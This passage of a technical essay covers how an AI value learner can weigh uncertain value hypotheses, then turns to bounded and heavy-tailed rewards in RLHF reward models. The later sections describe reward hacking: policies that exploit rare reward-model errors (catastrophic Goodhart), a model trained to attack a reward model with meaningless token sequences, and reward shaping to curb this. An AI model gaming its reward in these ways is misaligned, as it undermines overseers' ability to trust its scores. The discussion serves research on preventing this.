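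The second argument is based on how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in the agent's credence in it. The chance that the increase reverses the agent's choice between two options is proportional to the difference in value the theory assigns them, and the gain from a reversal equals that difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference, so making the expected gain equal for all theories means making their variances equal.

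The three tentatively preferred variance because of these arguments. Someone who worked with them on the problem was less positive in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, writing, "In a certain sense, this work failed".

### Which options count

Suppose the agent learns that it can leave the oven off with the door open or with the door closed. The door doesn't affect utility under either hypothesis, but there are now four options. The difference between high and low becomes 1.21 standard deviations under the cake hypothesis and 2.31 under the smoke hypothesis. Weighted by credence, these are 0.78 in favour of high and 0.81 in favour of low, so the agent switches to low, even though the only change was to split an option it was never going to choose.

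MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord deal with this by giving every option a size. If "off" has a size of 1/3 and is split into two versions, the versions share that 1/3 and the variances stay the same. The three would take the sizes from the agent's prior, meaning how likely it thought it was to face each option before it had any evidence. In a value learner, the designer chooses that prior, and so chooses the sizes.

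It is also unclear whether to rescale over the options in the present decision or over all the options an agent might ever face. Rescaling within one decision can produce cycles. Suppose that three hypotheses rank three options from best to worst as follows:

| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | C, B, A |
| 0.3 | A, C, B |
| 0.3 | B, A, C |

When there are only two options, rescaling makes the difference in utility between them the same size under every hypothesis, so the agent chooses the option favored by the hypotheses with more total credence. It therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

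MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to rescale over all possible options, which also allows a theory to treat some decisions as more important than others. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale over a narrower set of options, because nobody knows where a given option lies among all possible ones. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, some dependence on irrelevant options is unavoidable unless one hypothesis dictates every choice or the agent sometimes chooses an option that is worse than another under every hypothesis.

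### Expected values that cannot be rescaled

Giving each option a size also lets variance normalisation handle infinitely many options and some unbounded hypotheses. If option n has a size of 2⁻ⁿ and a value of n, the mean and the variance are both 2. But if its value is √(2ⁿ), the mean is about 2.41 and the variance is infinite, because the average square is the same divergent sum as the St Petersburg gamble's expectation. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would reduce every value to zero, so the hypothesis would lose all its influence. Range normalisation fails in both cases because there is no best option.

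A single option can also make rescaling impossible. Under the hypothesis that n cakes are worth n, a factory that might deliver a St Petersburg number of cakes has infinite expected value. The mean over all options is then infinite too, so the difference between the factory's value and the mean is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

The agent could instead rescale the values of outcomes before it takes expectations over them. There is an independent reason to do this, which MacAskill and colleagues credit to Christian Tarsney. Suppose an agent has a credence of 4/9 in theory 1 and 5/9 in theory 2, whose values depend on an unknown fact:

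| | Theory 1 (4/9) | Theory 2, fact true (2/9) | Theory 2, fact false (3/9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Theory 2 gives A an expected value of 8, B 10 and C 12. After rescaling, the two theories have equal and opposite preferences, so C wins because theory 2 has 5/9 of the credence. If the agent then learns that the fact is false, its credence in theory 1 rises to 4/7 and A wins, even though the evidence ruled out a case in which A was best. Treating facts and theories as one joint uncertainty avoids this reversal, and A wins both before and after the agent learns that the fact is false.

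However, rescaling outcomes does not make an infinite expectation finite. Dividing an unbounded utility function by a positive number leaves it unbounded, and a St Petersburg gamble still has infinite expected utility. Variance normalisation therefore stops amplifications from diverging together, but does not stop a single hypothesis from diverging by itself. Range normalisation would prevent both problems, but it requires every hypothesis to be bounded.

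### Blindness to stakes

Baker objects that equal influence makes an agent ignore real differences in stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's view that we should give up a great deal to help distant strangers and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises people to "just take it easy, man". Much more seems to be at stake if Singer is right, so this person should apparently spend far more time and money on helping others than on bowling. But normalisation gives the two views equal influence.

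Defenders of the method reply that equal influence is its purpose. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation for theories whose values cannot be compared. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake under Singer's view, an agent who rescales isn't ignoring such a fact. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that even where comparisons are possible, an agent might rescale to stop improbable theories with enormous stakes from determining every decision.

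This reply is stronger for a value learner than for Baker's person, who seems to know which outlook is more demanding. People's choices often reveal nothing about the scale of a utility function, in which case rescaling discards only an arbitrary number. But when people's mistakes reveal how much they care, rescaling discards that information.

Rescaling also treats near-indifference strangely. It stretches the gap between the best and worst options to full size even if that gap is a trillionth of a unit, but a hypothesis that ranks all options exactly equal has no influence, because there is no gap to stretch. So Dudeism's influence can depend heavily on whether it ranks effort very slightly below rest or exactly equal to it.

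Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that swamping and sensitivity to stakes are two sides of the same coin. In his example, a lottery winner has a credence of 0.4 in a view on which giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving to family is worth 10. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in another view, on which these are worth 40 and 60. The charity wins by 424 to 40, which seems a sensible response to the stakes, but large enough numbers would let a far less credible view win in the same way. (Rescaling over these two options would favour the family.)

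Makins proposes that agents replace each theory's values with their own desires, by asking how much they would want an option if the theory were true. This puts the options on one scale across all the theories. A person's desires usually reflect self-interest as well as morality. A value learner has no desires apart from its value hypotheses, so a designer would have to supply some.

### Acting on the most credible hypothesis

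An agent that follows the rule My Favorite Theory acts on the hypothesis in which it has the most credence and ignores the rest. A hypothesis with a credence of 10⁻⁹ has no influence, even if it assigns infinite values. But the agent also ignores a 49% chance of doing something terrible. And if the chosen hypothesis has an unbounded utility function, the agent's expected values may still be infinite or undefined.

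Like a credence threshold, the rule depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. An agent with a credence of 0.6 that only pies matter and 0.4 that only cakes matter will switch from pies to cakes if it splits the pie hypothesis into enough slightly different versions. MacAskill and colleagues see no way to solve this by assigning sizes to theories, as they do to options.

The agent also has no reason to investigate the hypotheses it ignores. If it judged everything by the pie hypothesis, it would refuse an answer even if getting it took no resources, because the answer could only lead it to make fewer pies.

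### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009) suggested a parliamentary model, which he called "a kind of metaphor". Each theory is assigned delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the agent should do. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea further. One version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Every delegate's vote then has some value to the others, whereas under majority voting a theory's delegates would never need to compromise if they held 51% of the seats.

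Delegates for an unbounded hypothesis might trade all their votes on ordinary matters for a slightly better chance of infinite value, but they would have few votes to trade if the agent's credence in that hypothesis were 10⁻⁹. If the hypothesis gives every option an undefined expected value, its delegates have no basis for voting.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and treat the decision as a bargain between parts of the agent, each committed to one theory. They use a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. For two hypotheses with credences c₁ and c₂, the agent maximises

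(U₁ − d₁)^c₁ × (U₂ − d₂)^c₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the values of the bargain under each hypothesis, and d₁ and d₂ are the values if they fail to agree. Multiplying U₁ and d₁ by a constant multiplies every score by the same amount, so amplifications have no effect.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor whose two theories disagree only about whether to give to global health or to the far future. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in the theory that favors global health and 0.4 in the other, each theory values donations in proportion to their size, and neither charity gets anything if the theories fail to agree. If she gives a share x to global health, the score is x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, which is highest at x = 0.6, so she splits her money 60–40. Under averaging, she would normally give it all to one charity. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing*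 (2022) examines a version of internal bargaining that first divides the agent's resources among the theories in proportion to credence.

The result depends on which decisions the agent includes in the same bargain. Suppose two equally credible hypotheses disagree about what to do on Monday and on Tuesday. Under the first hypothesis, following its recommendation is worth 10 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. Under the second, following its recommendation is worth 1 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. If the agent treats each day separately, the best bargain is a coin toss each time, with an expected total of 5.5 under each hypothesis. If it treats both days together, it can follow the first hypothesis on Monday and the second on Tuesday, for a total of 10 under each. The agent is then sensitive to stakes in a limited way, because it compares how much different decisions matter under the same hypothesis.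 When it treats the days separately, it strictly prefers the coin toss to either certain result, which violates the independence axiom.

Bargaining reduces swamping but does not eliminate it. The 2019 abstract describes it as only "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism than averaging. The formula shows how an unlikely hypothesis can still prevail:

| | Gain under hypothesis 1 (0.99) | Gain under hypothesis 2 (0.01) | Score |
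|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.40 |
| Option B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

The agent chooses B, which halves the gain under the hypothesis it is 99% sure of. Gains under an unbounded hypothesis can always differ by a ratio as extreme as 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1. If the gain under that hypothesis is infinite, the score is infinite however small the agent's credence in the hypothesis is, as long as the gain under the other hypothesis is positive.

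In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was better than bargaining. In the published version, they find that bargaining does much of what they had hoped, but so does maximising expected choiceworthiness if the agent compares theories by the structure of their values, as normalisation does. They leave open which is better.

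### Trimmed means and medians

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), Szabo, Such and colleagues designed two rules for artificial agents. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is only a 50% chance they are at home.

| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Average |
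|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

If the robot averages the values, it goes right, against the theory that it is 99% sure of. Under the first new rule, the trimmed mean, it sorts the theories by the value they give an action, removes theories with a total credence of up to k from each end, and averages the rest. With k = 0.1, this removes deontology and the robot goes left. It also goes left under the second rule, which chooses the action with the highest credence-weighted median value.

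The trimmed mean resembles tail discounting, but it removes extreme hypotheses instead of extreme outcomes. The agent must still calculate an expected value under each hypothesis first.

Szabo and colleagues also define fanaticism formally. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions the agent starts with, someone could add new theories with a total credence of at most k that decide the ranking by themselves, against the original theories. They prove that:

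- Averaging is k-fanatical for every k, however small. One new theory is enough if the differences between its values, multiplied by its credence, exceed all the differences between the existing averages.
- Maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst-case value under any theory, is also k-fanatical for every k.
- A trimmed mean that removes a share k from each end resists new theories with a total credence of k or less, but not those with more.
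- The median is not k-fanatical for any k below one half.

The result for the median is weaker than it sounds. To be fanatical in this sense, a rule must be vulnerable whatever theories the agent starts with, so a single counterexample is enough to clear it. Szabo and colleagues use an agent that starts with only one theory, which keeps more than half of the credence and therefore always sets the median. With credence more evenly divided, a very unlikely hypothesis can still decide the choice:

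| | Hypothesis 1 (0.495) | Hypothesis 2 (0.01) | Hypothesis 3 (0.495) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Option B | 4 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 4.5 |

The agent chooses A, although hypotheses with 99% of its credence favour B. A trimmed mean with k = 0.1 would choose B.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has more than half the credence, the median depends only on that theory, whatever the stakes. They suggest that trimming a moderate share may be the best compromise between sensitivity to stakes and sensitivity to credence.

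Both rules assume that the theories' values already share a scale and a zero point. A value learner would have to create that scale first, for example by normalisation. Unlike in ordinary averaging, the choice of zero point can change the agent's decision. Adding 100 to both of hypothesis 2's values in the last table leaves its preferences unchanged, but the medians become 10 for A and 104.5 for B, so the agent switches to B.

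The median can handle an infinite expected value if few enough hypotheses assign one, because the value goes at one end of the ordered list. But an undefined expected value has no place in the list, so the designer would also need a rule for where to put it.

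## Bounds and heavy tails in trained reward models

Designers of practical learning systems rarely discuss infinite expectations because their other choices already rule them out. A trained system has finitely many parameters, runs for finitely many steps and often receives rewards within a fixed range. The choice of range also changes what the system learns.

### Clipped rewards and discount factors

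*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used the same network design and settings for seven video games. During training, it counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 so that one learning rate could work for games with very different scores. Across the full set of 57 Atari games, the highest possible scores run from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

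Clipping also keeps the total finite. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted total lies between −100 and 100. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives the general limit, r_max/(1 − γ), for rewards of size at most r_max. If an episode has at most T steps, the total cannot exceed T × r_max even without discounting.

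Discounting alone does not guarantee a finite total reward. If rewards grow by 2% per step and the discount factor is 0.99, each discounted term is 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 times the previous one, so an endless sum diverges. Uncertainty about the discount factor γ can also make the expected total infinite, even for a constant reward, as happens with a uniform credence over γ between 0 and 1.

Clipping can make an agent pursue a different goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns at least 100 points and eating a pellet earns 25, but after clipping both are worth 1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets. Another agent, which received the full rewards and used Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets during training, learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In some other games, though, agents did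 worse without clipping. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if all nonzero rewards are larger than one, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it is rewarded instead of its total reward.

### The prior in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method that most resembles a value learner. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it as it watches demonstrations, usually assuming Boltzmann noise in the demonstrator's choices. It can then act on the mean reward function. In a known environment, a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over the reward functions equals its value under the mean reward function.

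The prior keeps that mean finite. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors and uses a uniform one. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends a uniform prior when the learner knows only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when rewards should lie near particular values. Uniform and Beta priors bound the rewards, while Gaussian and Laplacian priors allow rewards of any size but make large ones so improbable that the mean is still finite.

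Demonstrations may not make up for a bad prior. Suppose one action is worth nothing, another is worth an unknown amount R, and the demonstrator picks the second. The probability of this choice is 1/(1 + e^(−R)), which approaches 1 as R grows, so the choice is no evidence against enormous values of R. After the choice, the mean of R is finite if the prior is Gaussian but plus infinity if it is Cauchy, because the choice makes extreme negative values very improbable and leaves the extreme positive ones. As with amplifications, one observed mistake would make the mean finite, but only if the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is.

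The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports another problem with the mean reward function, found by Choi and Kim. The best policy under it can be inconsistent with the demonstrator's behaviour, because the mean includes many reward functions that fit the demonstrations badly. Choi and Kim use the most probable reward function instead. This avoids infinite averages because nothing is averaged, but the agent then ignores all its other hypotheses, as it does under My Favorite Theory.

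### Reward models trained on comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score each answer. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Under this model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

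The Bradley-Terry formula places no limit on the difference between two answers' rewards. If people prefer answer A to answer B 99% of the time, the difference is 4.6. At 99.99% it is 9.2, and if they always prefer A, no finite difference fits perfectly. A dataset often contains only one verdict on each pair, so the preferred answer has won every recorded comparison and training can keep pushing the rewards apart. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the best-fitting difference finite. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing answers with similar rewards to keep the difference from growing without limit.

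Theoretical work often assumes that rewards are bounded. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) assumes that the learned reward is at most B in absolute value on any answer the original model might give. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and R_max and clips estimated reward differences at 2R_max.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a reward model with a limited context window can read only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum. An ordinary reward model is also a single function, so there is no sum over infinitely many value hypotheses. But the maximum score may be far above the score of any normal answer.

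### Why a penalty may not contain a heavy tail

The closest practical problem to an infinite expectation is a reward model that very occasionally overrates an answer by an enormous amount. RLHF usually tries to limit such errors by penalising the trained model for departing from the model it started as, called the base model. Training maximises the average score minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

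KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give answer y.

Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base model, then for any reward level and any positive bound on KL divergence, however small, some policy has an average measured reward above that level and a KL divergence from the base model below that bound.

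The policy gives slightly more probability to answers with extreme scores. Suppose the base model's answers score more than t with probability t⁻³. A new policy raises the probability of scoring above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about

10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.0003.

Raising the threshold from a million to 10¹² reduces the divergence needed for the same gain to less than 10⁻⁹. If the chance of exceeding t fell like e^(−t), a gain of 10 would need a divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

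If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy's true value is about the same as the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit when the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. However, they think that errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of true value.

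A bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but here too the designer must apply the bound before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded curve to the average score, then subtracts the KL penalty. A tiny chance of an enormous score can still raise the average enough to bring the curve's output close to its maximum, with almost no penalty, so near-optimal policies have almost no true value. If the designer instead applies the curve to each answer's score, a chance of 10⁻⁵ can add at most 10⁻⁵ of the curve's range.

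### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so this was not an example of catastrophic Goodhart.

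Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the upper tails of reward scores are close to Gaussian across various prompts and models.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses toxicity scores to show that tails are difficult to measure. Zhou estimates a tail index, which is about 0 for a light tail and positive for a heavy one. Adding noise to a language model seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. For another model, the estimated index was 1.21, which would imply an infinite mean, even though toxicity scores cannot exceed 1. The apparent heavy tails disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale.

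But light tails do not make a reward model safe. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. They applied six reward models to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are Gaussian, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

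N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 answers. Beyond that, generating more answers makes the final choice worse.

### Training with artificially heavy tails

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty by making a reward model's scores heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers, but with a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps and judged its answers with a stronger reward model that they had not used in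 training.

With the unmodified scores, the KL penalty worked reasonably well. With the higher powers, the training score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues also tried Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is

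log Σ π(y)²/π₀(y).

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18 for the policy that raises a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, while the KL divergence is 0.0003. With Rényi penalties of orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall, because β was 1 throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

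In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to attack a reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including meaningless ones. Under the KL penalty, extreme scores became more common, and a separate reward model's rating of the answers rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, that rating levelled off. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text but still give extreme scores to a policy that searches for them.

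### Training with bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways to transform a reward model's scores before training on them. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future rewards. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50%, adjusted for length, means no improvement:

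| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits depend on the running mean and rise with the scores. The logarithm of a sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. The most successful method uses 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as the reward, where x is the answer's score minus that of an answer from the original model. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the new answer. When the probability is 99%, doubling x raises it to 99.99%, which adds less than 0.01 to the reward. In Fu and colleagues' tests, probabilities above about 80% were a poor guide to the answers'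 quality.

The sigmoid's centre matters as well as its bounds. Applying the sigmoid to the original score, without first subtracting a reference score, did substantially worse than using the centred version. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with minimum–maximum rescaling but stayed high with the centred sigmoid.

Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards help because they make the critic's task easier. They prove that the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)² if every reward is between −1 and 1. With their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, so the bound is too loose to show much about how far the variance falls in practice. Better evidence comes from GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, where bounding made less difference. With GRPO, Llama3.1-8B ended with a win rate of about 52% using the original scores and about 62% using the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B-Base,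 the original scores did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues also found that bounding did little for the best win rate reached during training and helped mainly by preventing a later collapse.

A stronger KL penalty also helped with PPO, but it can limit useful learning. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies training on automatically checked answers, raising the penalty's coefficient to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

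Hard caps have a similar drawback. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) finds that capping scores reduces reward hacking but treats excellent answers the same as acceptable ones, and sometimes gives worse results than no cap.

A cap can do more harm when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, which should care about large gains and losses. Suppose one strategy earns 0.5 units every day, while another earns 1 unit with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. The second loses about 9 units a day on average. If the designer clips daily rewards to between −1 and 1, the second strategy appears to earn an average of 0.98 a day, and the agent chooses it.
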